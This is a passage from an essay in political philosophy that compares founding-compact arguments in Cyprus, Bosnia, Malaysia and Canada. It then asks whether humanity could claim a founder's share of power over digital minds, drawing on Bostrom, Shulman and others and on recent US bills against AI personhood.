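Turkish Cypriot leaders argue that their community co-founded the republic and is the political equal of the Greek Cypriots. Leaders of both communities signed the London agreement of 1959, although Greece and Turkey had already settled its main terms and neither community voted on the constitution. But even if the agreement is binding, an appeal to the founding supports only the terms the founders agreed to, as with Prussia's 17 votes. The agreement promised Turkish Cypriots 30 per cent of the seats and a set of vetoes. The United Nations has also used "political equality" in a looser sense. In 1990 its Secretary-General described it as effective participation by both communities in federal decisions, and said it did not require equal numbers in every branch of government.

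A later Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, proposed what amounted to a new founding. His federation would have had a Senate of 24 Greek Cypriots and 24 Turkish Cypriots, and a lower chamber based on population, with at least a quarter of the seats for each of the two constituent states. In the draft in the United Nations' *Basis for a Comprehensive Settlement of the Cyprus Problem* (2003), each side negotiates "as the political equal of the other". In the final text, published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2004), Greek Cypriots and Turkish Cypriots adopt the agreement by "exercising our inherent constitutive power". If both communities had accepted the plan, Turkish Cypriots would have had a much better claim to equal seats than they had under the 1960 settlement, because living people would have agreed to the terms.

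The communities voted separately on 24 April 2004. According to the Cyprus Mail's *The Peace Processes*, 64.9 per cent of Turkish Cypriots voted for the plan and 75.8 per cent of Greek Cypriots voted against it, so it failed. It would also have failed in a single combined count, because Greek Cypriots were so much more numerous. It is hard to tell how many Greek Cypriot voters were objecting to the equal Senate. Annan had finished the text himself after talks stalled. In a letter to him, published by the Permanent Mission of Cyprus to the United Nations, the Greek Cypriot side complained that the plan largely ignored its concerns, above all about security.

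By then it was also unclear who counted as a Turkish Cypriot. Excluding settlers from Turkey, an International Expert Panel put Turkish Cypriots at 11 per cent of the population and Greek Cypriots at about 80 per cent. On those figures, each Turkish Cypriot would have had about seven times a Greek Cypriot's weight in the Senate. The panel also estimated that half the Turkish Cypriot community had emigrated since 1974 and that more than 120,000 settlers had arrived. When a community's share of power is fixed, each member who emigrates leaves more power to those who stay. If the settlers count as members, people with no connection to the 1960 founding share the power reserved for a founding community.

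Turkish Cypriots have a better argument as a minority than as founders. After the killings of 1963 and 1964, the prospect of losing every vote was frightening, which is a good reason to give them vetoes over decisions that threaten their community, whoever founded the republic.

### Three constituent peoples in Bosnia

The Dayton Agreement ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1995, and one of its annexes is the country's constitution. The preamble calls Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs "constituent peoples", and the constitution classes all other citizens as "Others". The country has two main parts, called Entities. Most Bosniacs and Croats live in the Federation, and most Serbs live in Republika Srpska. Each constituent people has one member of the three-person Presidency and five seats in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber, which must approve every law. The table applies the 2013 census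 figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) to those seats.

| | Share of population | Seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniacs | 50.0% | 5 | 353,000 |
| Serbs | 30.8% | 5 | 217,000 |
| Croats | 15.4% | 5 | 109,000 |
| Others | 3.7% | 0 | none |

Three of a people's five delegates can declare a bill destructive of that people's vital interests. The bill then needs a majority among each people's delegates. After the 2022 elections, one Croat party and one Serb party each held three of their people's five seats, so each could make this declaration without support from other parties.

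The constitution also ties each people to a territory. Bosniac and Croat delegates come from the Federation and Serb delegates from Republika Srpska, so a Serb in Sarajevo or a Bosniac in Banja Luka cannot serve. People excluded this way, together with the Others, numbered roughly 390,000 in 2013, about one citizen in nine.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for Bosnia and Herzegovina's Presidency or House of Peoples without declaring themselves Bosniacs, Croats or Serbs. Both had held prominent public posts, and Finci was the country's ambassador to Switzerland. They challenged the rule before the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009).

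The Court accepted that the rule had served a legitimate purpose. The ceasefire of 1995 was fragile, and peace depended on the approval of the three peoples. This "could explain, without necessarily justifying" the absence of other communities from the talks. But the judges found that the exclusion had become disproportionate. Conditions had improved. The former enemies had given up control of their separate forces in 2005, and parliament had amended the constitution in 2009. Other forms of power-sharing would not shut anyone out. Bosnia had also promised to bring its election rules up to European standards, first on joining the Council of Europe in 2002 and again in a 2008 agreement with the European Union. The Court found discrimination by fourteen votes to three for the House of Peoples and by sixteen to one for the Presidency.

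Judge Ljiljana Mijović, who dissented on the House of Peoples, observed that the groups left out of the settlement had not taken sides in the war. Roma and Jews were not founders because nobody needed their signature to stop the fighting. The bargain version of the compact argument is least attractive here, because it gives groups standing in proportion to the harm they could do by refusing to sign.

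In the strongest dissent, Judge Giovanni Bonello argued that Dayton had persuaded enemies to "substitute dialogue for dynamite" and that a distant court could not know when the danger had passed. He asked whether two men's right to stand for election should outweigh the peace of a whole country. His worry is serious, but it rests on the danger of renewed war and weakens as that danger declines. The mediators at Dayton had accepted the ethnic rules reluctantly, and they added a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law, hoping that Bosnia would phase the rules out. Bosnia's Constitutional Court has since held that the Convention does not rank above the constitution.

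Sejdić and Finci won because the rules barred them from standing for election. The Court did not object to giving peoples of different sizes the same number of seats, although this gives a Bosniac less than a third of a Croat's weight, and it accepted that Bosnia might still need power-sharing. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had suggested capping each people's seats so that Others could win some, but it preferred to abolish the House of Peoples and move the veto to the lower chamber. It also pointed out that the House does not protect the smaller Entity as a federal chamber normally would, since two-thirds of the members of both chambers come from the Federation.

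Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser in Sarajevo, complained that the same rules prevented him from voting for the candidates he preferred, whatever their ethnicity or place of residence. Unlike the earlier complaint about standing for office, his concerned voting (Strasbourg Observers 2025). A chamber of the Court agreed with him in 2023 by six votes to one, but on 25 June 2025 the Grand Chamber declared his case inadmissible. It held that he had abused the right of application, partly by making unfounded accusations against the Court's president. It also held that he had not shown how the rules harmed him personally compared with voters in Republika Srpska, who cannot vote across the boundary either. The Grand Chamber nevertheless repeated that the eligibility rules were discriminatory and regretted that Bosnia had still not carried out the earlier judgments.

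In February 2026 the European Court of Human Rights extended those judgments. *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) concerned Zlatan Begić, a member of the lower chamber whom two colleagues had nominated to help chair it. The chamber refused to vote on him because he declares no affiliation with a constituent people. The Court found this discriminatory, and reached the same conclusion about the Federation's presidency in *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026). The Court dismissed two challenges to the role of the House of Peoples itself on the same day, according to N1's *ECHR issues four rulings on BiH* (2026).

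Bosnia voted again on 4 October 2026 with the rules unchanged. Eight days later, Faktor's *Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao* reported that a working group on constitutional reform, due to finish by February, had two rival proposals and had postponed meeting because of the summer, holidays and the election campaign. Any amendment needs the consent of the House of Peoples, so the founding peoples' delegates can block a change that would let others join them.

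### Malaysia's social contract

Article 153 of Malaysia's constitution makes the king responsible for safeguarding the "special position" of the Malays and of the natives of Sabah and Sarawak. It lets him reserve for them a reasonable proportion of civil service posts, scholarships, university places and business licences. The share of power it fixes is mainly in administration and the economy, since it does not reserve seats in parliament.

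Defenders of the Malays' special position describe it as one side of a social contract made before Malaya's independence in 1957. Malays were then about half the population, Chinese about 37 per cent and Indians about 11 per cent. Many Chinese and Indian residents were not citizens. The main Malay party and its Chinese and Indian partners agreed on a constitution that made everyone born in the country after independence a citizen and made it easier for existing residents to register. The defenders hold that non-Malays accepted the Malays' special position in return. Abdullah Ahmad, a member of parliament from the main Malay party, popularised the phrase "social contract" in a 1986 speech that also defended Malay political dominance.

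This bargain argument is better than most. The non-Malays received citizenship, which was valuable and permanent, and it seems unfair for their descendants to keep it while withdrawing the concession made in return. Defenders can add that Malays were poor, and that in 1970 Malays and other indigenous groups owned less than 3 per cent of company shares. But poverty justifies help for poor people of any origin, and only for as long as they are poor.

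Critics dispute what the parties promised. The Reid Commission, which drafted the constitution, found little opposition to continuing the existing preferences for a time but considerable opposition to continuing them for long, and it proposed a review after fifteen years. The final text dropped the deadline. Defenders can fairly reply that the parties could have set an end date and chose not to. But omitting an end date is not a promise of permanence, and the same article requires the king to protect the "legitimate interests of other communities".

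A deeper objection is that most Chinese and Indian Malaysians today were born in the country, often to parents who were born there too. Citizenship may have been a concession to an adult immigrant in 1957, but a state owes it to people born there and cannot demand something in return. Nor can anyone infer their consent from silence, because after deadly riots in 1969, parliament amended the constitution so that the law could punish people for questioning Article 153, even in parliamentary debate. Changing the article also requires the consent of the Conference of Rulers, which includes the hereditary Malay rulers.

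The article does not assign its benefits by order of arrival, either. The Orang Asli, whose ancestors lived on the peninsula before the Malays, had no party at the negotiations and are not among the beneficiaries, though another clause permits laws to protect them.

### Canada's rival compacts

Canadians have argued about two different founding agreements. In the 1880s Oliver Mowat, premier of Ontario, and Honoré Mercier, premier of Quebec, championed the view that Confederation in 1867 was a compact among provinces, which the federal government could not change alone. The history fits this view poorly. Three British colonies united, and the British statute that created the federation also divided one of them, the Province of Canada, into Ontario and Quebec. Nova Scotians elected opponents of the union to 18 of their 19 federal seats in 1867 and asked to leave, but the British government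 refused.

The Supreme Court of Canada considered the compact theory in 1981, when Pierre Trudeau's government wanted to ask Britain to amend the constitution despite the opposition of eight provinces. The majority on the legal question held that such theories belonged to politics rather than law. It also thought the full version factually untenable, because Ottawa had created Alberta and Saskatchewan out of federal territory. A different majority held that constitutional convention required substantial provincial consent, which gave the provinces a say based on established practice rather than on the founding.

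Henri Bourassa, a Quebec politician and journalist, argued in the early twentieth century that Confederation was also a compact between two peoples, French and English Canadians, and that it protected French speakers in every province. In 1963 the federal government instructed a royal commission to recommend how to develop Confederation as "an equal partnership between the two founding races".

The choice between these theories matters a great deal for Quebec, which is one of ten parties to the union if provinces founded Canada but home to one of only two if peoples did. In 1982 the Supreme Court rejected Quebec's claim to a veto based on the two-peoples theory, because other governments had never recognised such a veto. The Charlottetown Accord of 1992 was an attempt to satisfy both theories. It would have given every province six senators and permanently guaranteed Quebec a quarter of the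 seats in the House of Commons. Quebec then had about a quarter of the population, so the guarantee would at first have taken almost no seats from other Canadians, but its share has since fallen below 23 per cent. Canadian voters rejected the accord in a referendum.

Indigenous peoples object that Canada had more than two founding peoples. They had governed themselves for thousands of years before the French or English arrived, and they later made treaties with the Crown, but nobody invited them to the conferences that designed Confederation. The statute of 1867 mentions them as a subject for federal legislation, in the phrase "Indians, and Lands reserved for the Indians". The royal commission acknowledged that its instructions did not mention them. In June 1990 Elijah Harper, an Oji-Cree member of Manitoba's legislature, refused the unanimous consent the legislature needed to debate the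 Meech Lake Accord before its deadline. The accord, which would have recognised Quebec as a distinct society, lapsed.

One could read the objection as a request to be recognised as a third founder, with a matching share of power. The Charlottetown Accord moved partway towards this by promising Aboriginal seats in the Senate. The legal scholar James Youngblood Henderson defends a more radical reading, which he calls treaty federalism. He argues that First Nations made their own agreements with the Crown, that these stand beside the Confederation of 1867, and that First Nations kept whatever authority they did not give up. A nation in that position has little need of a fixed share of federal power, because its main claim is to govern itself and to have Canada honour the treaties.

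### What being first can prove

The Indigenous objection rests on Indigenous peoples' presence before the founding. Jeremy Waldron examined that argument in *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy*, a lecture published in 2003. He pointed out that people may be indigenous because their ancestors were the first human beings in a place, or because their ancestors were there when European colonists came. He argued that each fact supports a different principle, and that neither proves as much as people suppose.

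The principle of first occupancy is that whoever takes unoccupied land wrongs nobody, because there is nobody to displace. This gives the first settlers a fair start, but only on land they actually used, and only if they really were first. The principle of prior occupancy requires less. Under it, people should respect an established society whatever its origins, because overthrowing one causes violence and ruins the lives that people have built around it. European colonisers plainly violated this principle. But it protects any established order, and after several generations that includes the colonists' descendants, which is why Waldron's title refers to "last occupancy".

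In the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, the two principles lead to very different results. The Moriori were the first people there, but in 1835 two Māori tribes invaded from the mainland, killed many of them and enslaved the rest. In 1870 New Zealand's Native Land Court, which generally recognised whoever had held land in 1840, awarded more than 97 per cent of the main island to the invaders. Someone who objects to that ruling cannot base Indigenous claims on prior occupancy alone.

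Waldron also relies on Immanuel Kant's idea that people who cannot avoid living side by side must form a legal order together, whoever they are and however they came to be neighbours. If that is right, the order in which people arrived does not determine anyone's share in the government they form.

Defenders of Indigenous claims reply that these claims do not rest on prior occupancy alone. In *Indigenous Difference and the Constitution of Canada* (2001), the legal scholar Patrick Macklem also grounds them in cultural difference, prior sovereignty and the making of treaties. European powers recognised one another as sovereign but denied Indigenous nations the same status without good reason. On this account, the wrong was the unequal treatment of political communities, which would have been unjust even if Indigenous nations had arrived only a century before the Europeans. The Supreme Court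 of Canada used similar terms in 2004, when it described treaties as reconciling pre-existing Aboriginal sovereignty with the sovereignty the Crown had assumed.

They can also use Waldron's second principle to support the opposite conclusion. Many Indigenous nations still have their own laws and institutions, so they are part of the established order that the principle protects. A state that overrides their authority today causes the kind of disruption the principle forbids.

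I think these replies succeed against the suggestion that Indigenous claims are merely about who came first.

A nation's past sovereignty and a grave wrong done to it are grounds for self-government, the return of some land and a veto over changes to the treaties. They give less support to a fixed share of seats in a common parliament, because neither entitles the nation's members to extra votes on matters that affect everyone equally.

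## Whether humanity could claim the standing of a founding party

A digital mind is an AI system, or a computer emulation of a human brain, that has or might have interests or political claims of its own. No country yet lets one vote. A country that did would become a mixed order of human and digital members, and its humans might soon be a small minority. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, so a few digital minds could become a population far larger than humanity in less than a human lifetime. Democratic principles would then give the digital majority political control, including over welfare payments and property law.

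National theory offers humans little protection against this, because it allots seats by the number of persons. Compact theory looks more promising. Humans could ask for what Delaware got in the Senate, a share that stays the same however many people live elsewhere. The argument would run as follows:

1. Human societies governed themselves before any digital mind existed.
2. Digital minds enter the political order only by human decision.
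3. Those who control entry may set the terms of entry.
4. An equal share for humanity, such as half the seats in one chamber, is a term they may set.
5. So humanity may keep that share, however many digital minds there come to be.

This argument is stronger in one respect than Luther Martin's at Philadelphia. Humans undeniably governed themselves before any digital minds existed, whereas James Wilson could deny that New Jersey had ever been independent of Virginia. Humans also have more control over who joins, because they could decline to create digital minds at all, while New Jersey could only refuse to unite with Virginia.

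But creating a digital mind and admitting it to membership are separate decisions that different people may make. A company could build a million digital minds before any legislature had considered their status. The legislature would then be setting terms for beings who already lived under its laws, and it could no longer keep them out by not creating them.

### One party or two hundred

Delaware had a convention with authority to ratify the Constitution on its behalf, but nobody has authority to sign for humanity, which is divided among about two hundred countries. If the United States admitted digital minds and reserved half of the Senate for humans, the American people would have set those terms, and Kenyans would have neither agreed to them nor gained anything from them. If every country did the same, the result would be about two hundred separate arrangements, none with humanity as a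 party. The countries could make a treaty instead, but compact theory would then treat them, rather than humanity, as the founders.

One could follow Habermas and imagine a founding convention at which every human had a voice. This could help identify fair terms, but the compact argument is supposed to rest on an actual promise, which an imagined convention cannot supply.

Compact theory gives communities equal shares whatever their size, so each share depends on how many communities there are. Humanity gets half only if all digital minds count as a single community. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to come in many varieties, some of which differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If they formed 99 communities, humanity would get one per cent. If each human state counted separately, humans would have two-thirds of the seats against those 99. Having been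 there first does not settle how to count communities. Quebec's share similarly depended on whether it was counted as one of ten provinces or one of two peoples.

### No one on the other side

If humans set the terms before creating any digital minds, they could not rely on the promise version of the compact argument, because no digital mind would have existed to promise them anything. Humans could promise one another to keep half the seats, but that promise would bind digital minds no more than the bargain of 1787 bound the people it left out.

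The bargain version requires digital minds to have received something in return, and the obvious candidate is existence. But they did not yet exist to accept the offer, and parents do not get extra votes over their children for having created them. A later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), instead puts the obligation on the creator. It holds that anyone who creates an AI with moral status must consider its welfare, and that AIs able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it. Even an AI that approves of having been created could object to its share of the seats.

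A founding on these terms would resemble the charter of a new colony, or the admission of Wyoming from federal territory, more than a treaty. Even the Wyoming comparison is too favorable to the argument, because Wyoming's settlers existed beforehand and had chosen to move there.

A defender can reply that since humans may refuse to create digital minds, they may also create them with reduced political rights, and that the minds would have no complaint because they would otherwise not exist. But the same reasoning would let a couple have a child in order to keep it as a servant, as long as the child's life was worth living. The couple may not do this, even though they may decide not to have a child. American law has a similar limit. Under *Coyle v. Smith*, Congress may refuse to admit a new state but may not admit it with less power than the existing states.

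The limit matters most if digital minds are persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person without having feelings. They use John Rawls's test, on which a person has a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a view of what is good. They doubt that current systems pass, but think developers may soon be able to design some that do. Rawls called persons "self-authenticating" sources of valid claims, meaning that their claims count without anyone else granting them standing. Humans could decide whether to create such beings, but once these beings existed, their claims to a say would therefore not depend on the terms of entry.

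Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour working out afresh what humans and artificial persons would owe each other, and do not conclude that both should have the same rights. They reason that the two groups would differ in what makes someone the same individual over time, what they need to survive and why they cooperate. Those differences might justify different rules, but having arrived later is not one of them.

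### Ratification and engineered consent

A later vote by the digital minds could repair the founding only if it was fair, and a fair vote would at least have to guarantee that those who voted no could go on running. Rhode Island's consent to the Constitution was no less valid because it came late, but Rhode Island could have refused and kept its own government. A digital mind that refused might depend on hardware owned by the people whose terms it had rejected.

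A more serious problem is that humans would create the digital minds, and so would decide how many of them voted and, to a large extent, what they wanted. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people may engineer new minds to uphold rights and privileges for "human incumbents", the humans already living when digital minds arrive. They think such an arrangement could be defensible, and more so if the digital minds endorsed it. But they treat as a further question whether there is something wrong with designing a mind's preferences to ensure it consents.

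One approach to this question compares digital minds with children. Parents and teachers try to pass on respect for existing institutions by talking, explaining and scolding. Many people would be more troubled by a plan to alter sperm and eggs so that children were born respectful, because it would bypass the child's own mind and will.

Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, whereas programmers have to train a system towards some objective and may as well choose one with good results. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the implanted one. For example, a daughter might feel so guilty about disappointing her parents that she sacrifices too much else. Designers might be able to build a digital mind without that conflict, or add its concern for humans with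 a "light touch" that leaves it free to pursue its other goals.

These replies help to show that the engineering need not harm the mind, but they do not make its vote good evidence that the terms are fair, because the same method could probably produce a yes to any terms. Programmers who could make minds content with half the seats could probably make them content with a tenth, or with none.

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman think that designing AIs to have particular motivations is not generally wrong, and that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. But they do not think consent reliably protects an engineered AI, even one as capable as a human adult. They also worry that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass, because employers would want such workers. And they would avoid creating a mind likely to be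 miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

Safety also gives humans a reason to shape digital minds before any vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that the usual ways of doing this could seriously wrong a system that merits moral consideration. The main example is Emma, an imaginary brain emulation that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers confine her, watch her, secretly test her in virtual settings and change her goals. If Emma then voted to ratify humanity's terms, her makers could hardly present the result as free consent. Yet few people would want to give political power to a digital mind whose goals nobody had checked. Bradley and Saad would delay creating such systems until developers have resolved these ethical problems.

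Some votes would be better evidence than Emma's. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a digital mind review and veto later changes to it, as a safeguard against harmful ones. Similarly, a copy saved before its makers adjusted its attitude to humans could vote on the terms of union. An emulation of someone who had formed her political views as an ordinary adult would be an even better voter. If many such minds agreed when they could safely have refused, their agreement would carry some weight. It would not settle the question for minds created the following year, who would have had no part in the agreement, just as Californians had no part in framing the Constitution in 1787.

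### A compromise judged twice

Because consent is such weak support, much depends on whether the terms are fair in themselves. Shulman and Bostrom discuss fairness mainly in terms of resources. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human can. A digital mind might qualify because it needs few resources to run, thinks thousands of times faster than a human, or can feel more intense pleasure. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

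Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would rate the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. An ordinary human might rate it at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even their 0.01 per cent would be a fortune for humans. Both sides have reason to prefer the split before anyone knows which side will prevail or which moral view is right.

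This is the nearest thing in Shulman and Bostrom's paper to a founding bargain, but its appeal does not depend on who came first. The terms must be attractive beforehand and still be permissible to enforce once digital minds exist and one side would gain by abandoning the terms. To judge whether a measure is permissible, Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept it among humans in similar circumstances. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many babies each person made. Similar limits on digital minds might therefore be acceptable.

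A permanent half share for founders does badly on this test. If most people in a country were born by some new method, and the families already there kept half the seats permanently, the people born by the new method would object, much as citizens outside the recognised groups have objected in Bosnia. Hearing that the old families had set the terms before these people were born would hardly satisfy them.

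Shulman and Bostrom consider other defences of human privilege. On some theories of justice as a bargain, humans could claim a large share if they were much more powerful than digital minds when the bargain was made. That would justify the privilege only while humans remained more powerful, but a founder's share is supposed to protect them after they have lost that power. Communities might also be entitled to favour their own members, as states do when they give more help to poor citizens than to poorer foreigners. But a digital mind that had worked for years as someone's adviser or assistant might belong to that person's community more fully than a stranger in another country. Shulman and Bostrom write that before defending any such privilege, people should consider how often others have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals.

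### A founder's claim or a preference for humans

Both papers recommend two non-discrimination principles that Bostrom had earlier proposed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under both principles, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Substrate non-discrimination applies this to beings that run on different materials, such as neurons and silicon, and ontogeny non-discrimination applies it to beings that came into existence differently, for instance if one was born and the other built.

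Founder status need not violate either principle. Bostrom and Shulman accept that two beings with equal moral status may have different claims, because someone made a promise to one of them or is the parent of the other. A human could therefore say that her larger share rests on what her community did at the founding, not on her being made of flesh.

Two imaginary cases test whether humanity's claim to a founder's share rests on having taken part in the founding. Suppose a human is born fifty years after the founding, while a digital mind helped to draft the constitution, bargained over its terms and voted to ratify it. If taking part is what counts, only the digital mind is a founder. Someone who would give the founder's share to the human but not to the digital mind is relying on species.

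It is hard to see how a founder's share for humanity could stay open to newcomers and still protect humans as a group for long. The usual argument for extending the share to newborn humans is that a community outlives its members, so they inherit what earlier humans won, as Delawareans do. But anyone can become a Delawarean by moving to Delaware. If digital minds could join the human community on similar terms, they might soon hold most of its reserved seats, and the seats would no longer protect humans. If they could never join, the share would depend on how a being came to exist.

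Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions to the principles. Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so a pet or a human baby may have a higher status than its own capacities would give it. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because that person could so easily have had typical human abilities. Both views raise the status of beings whose own capacities might otherwise leave them with too little, but neither gives humans a higher status than digital minds that can already reason and feel as humans do.

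Bostrom and Shulman add a qualification that offers a better basis for human privilege. They say that the principles matter most for preventing an abused caste of machines, and that society may have to limit how it applies them to reach a framework that most people can accept. Special terms for humans might make a peaceful settlement possible, at least for a time. Such terms would be a practical concession, like the one Madison made to the small states, and people could revise them later.

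### Founders who become digital

Emulations make inheritance harder still. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that the person could survive as the emulation much as a patient survives a coma. Suppose a woman votes for the founding agreement at sixty and has her brain emulated at ninety. If she survives, the emulation is a founder. Taking away her share because she now runs on silicon would conflict with the principle of substrate non-discrimination. If she keeps it, the share reserved for humans starts to pass to digital minds, even before anyone decides how to count her copies.

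Roger Sherman's reason for being fair to newcomers, that one's own family may be among them, also applies to humans who expect to become emulations or to have digital children.

Emma is a harder case because she began as an average of thousands of volunteers' brains and is not the continuation of any one of them. She has a claim if descent from founders is enough, since she descends from thousands of them. If only surviving founders count, neither she nor any human child has a claim.

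If humanity earned its share by building the societies that made digital minds possible, most of the people who earned it are dead. Bostrom and Shulman consider including past generations in humanity's allocation, for example by carrying out their wishes, and find it very plausible that past generations should get more than 1 per cent of that allocation. This makes some sense for resources, which trustees could spend on behalf of the dead, but not for votes, which the dead cannot cast.

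### What humans would have at stake

Humans have much better grounds for protection than having come first. One is reliance. By the time digital minds arrive, people will have trained for jobs, saved for old age and had children on the assumption that human institutions would continue. Shulman and Bostrom describe how quickly those plans could fail. If cheap copies of digital minds keep multiplying, wages could fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to feed a human. An equal basic income for everyone would shrink in the same way. A government that spent the money wherever it did the most good might pay for a year of digital life rather than a day of human life.

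Humans in a mixed order would also face the prospect of being outvoted on everything that matters most to them. Wyoming has few people, but on most subjects they share interests with millions of other Americans. Humans would need food, clean air and medical care that most voters did not need, and they could not catch up in numbers. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as in the past, but at digital speed, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them to reach old age.

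These claims are strong, but a human born long after the founding could make them just as well as one who signed the agreement. They would be equally strong if digital minds had come first. Shulman and Bostrom likewise compare humans to minorities that societies protect despite the expense, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

In their later paper, they suggest three minimum levels for humanity's share and say the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. The second is that each person should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The third and most ambitious is that "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction, for example 10 per cent, of all accessible natural resources and wealth, spread broadly among people.

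If each of about eight billion people received a quadrillionth of the total, humanity would hold 0.0008 per cent. The split in the earlier paper gives humans about 12 times that, or 0.01 per cent, and 10 per cent is a thousand times more again. Bostrom and Shulman propose all of these figures tentatively. None comes from a theory of founding, and even 10 per cent is well short of half.

They are also proposals about resources rather than votes. Someone who owns a tenth of the land can mostly decide what happens on that tenth, but a group with half the seats in a chamber can block laws for everybody. That includes laws that might hardly affect humans, such as those on how digital minds store their memories or treat their copies. The need for food and safety directly supports a claim to resources, but it supports a claim to votes only where humans need votes to keep what they have.

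A digital majority could change property law, so a guaranteed 10 per cent would last only as long as the majority allowed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making most of the population contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, but this brings back the problem of engineered consent. In the later paper they describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement such as a guarantee of minority rights. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together if each could detect any hidden flaw the other put in. If humans were less capable than the digital minds, it would be safer for humans to design the bot and for the digital minds to inspect it, although humans might not be able to build one good enough.

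A veto limited to decisions that threatened human survival or property would be another safeguard. It would resemble the protections that Turkish Cypriots could reasonably ask for as a minority, and it would leave other decisions to ordinary voting.

### Controlling entry in 2026

Some people already want terms of entry that keep digital minds out. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes a principle headed "No AI Personhood", under which governments must not make AI systems legal persons and developers should not design systems that deserve to be persons.

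The second part is easier to defend, because if developers obeyed it there would be nobody to exclude. It relies on humanity's control over whether such beings are created, which makes humanity's position stronger than New Jersey's was. But if one developer ignored it, the first part would deny legal standing to a deserving being, and the Declaration has no provision for that case. Bradley and Saad agree that not creating such systems is the most obvious way to avoid mistreating them, but they warn that this may be unrealistic and may not last.

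American state legislatures have concentrated on the first part. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026, by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 (FastDemocracy). Its law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and all types of machine from the legal meaning of "person". The original bill would also have defined a natural person as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, but an amendment removed that definition (LegiList, *SB 837*).

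Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) last records it on the Senate's agenda in April. By June, the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, was talking about reintroducing revised versions of some of his AI proposals, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in August.

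The sponsors have not argued that humans founded the political order. Tennessee's pointed to robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots standing for election, in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Maynard as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He and others also want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. If AI systems are like hammers, there is no second party and no need for terms of entry, but this reasoning does not cover a system that is unlike a hammer.

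The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go furthest. No AI system could own property, and anything it earned or made would belong to the person responsible for the system. Digital minds would therefore have neither votes nor resources. The bill covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which seems to include an emulation of a human brain. A founder who became an emulation in Ohio could lose her house and savings, and the state could not recognise her as anyone's spouse.

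In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, objects that these laws and bills treat an open scientific question as closed. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the measures has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. Rost would accept a ban on personhood now if it lapsed after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or if they had to reconsider it after a finding by a body such as the National Academies.

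He overstates when he says the laws close the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote. But only humans could cast that vote. Bostrom and Shulman observe that existing AI systems, like most animals, generally cannot defend any interests they have against the people who make and use them. The AI systems would need human advocates to ask for the repeal.

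## What a union of human and digital persons would owe its members

The national theory of union allots seats by number of persons, regardless of which group came first. If digital minds are persons, they would control the legislature once they outnumbered humans, and James Wilson's argument against giving Delaware an equal vote would then apply to humanity.

### Persons without feelings

Most writers on the moral standing of AI systems ask whether the systems can feel anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar base their case for persons without feelings on the two capacities in Rawls's test, which he called the moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them to particular cases and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of one's own good.

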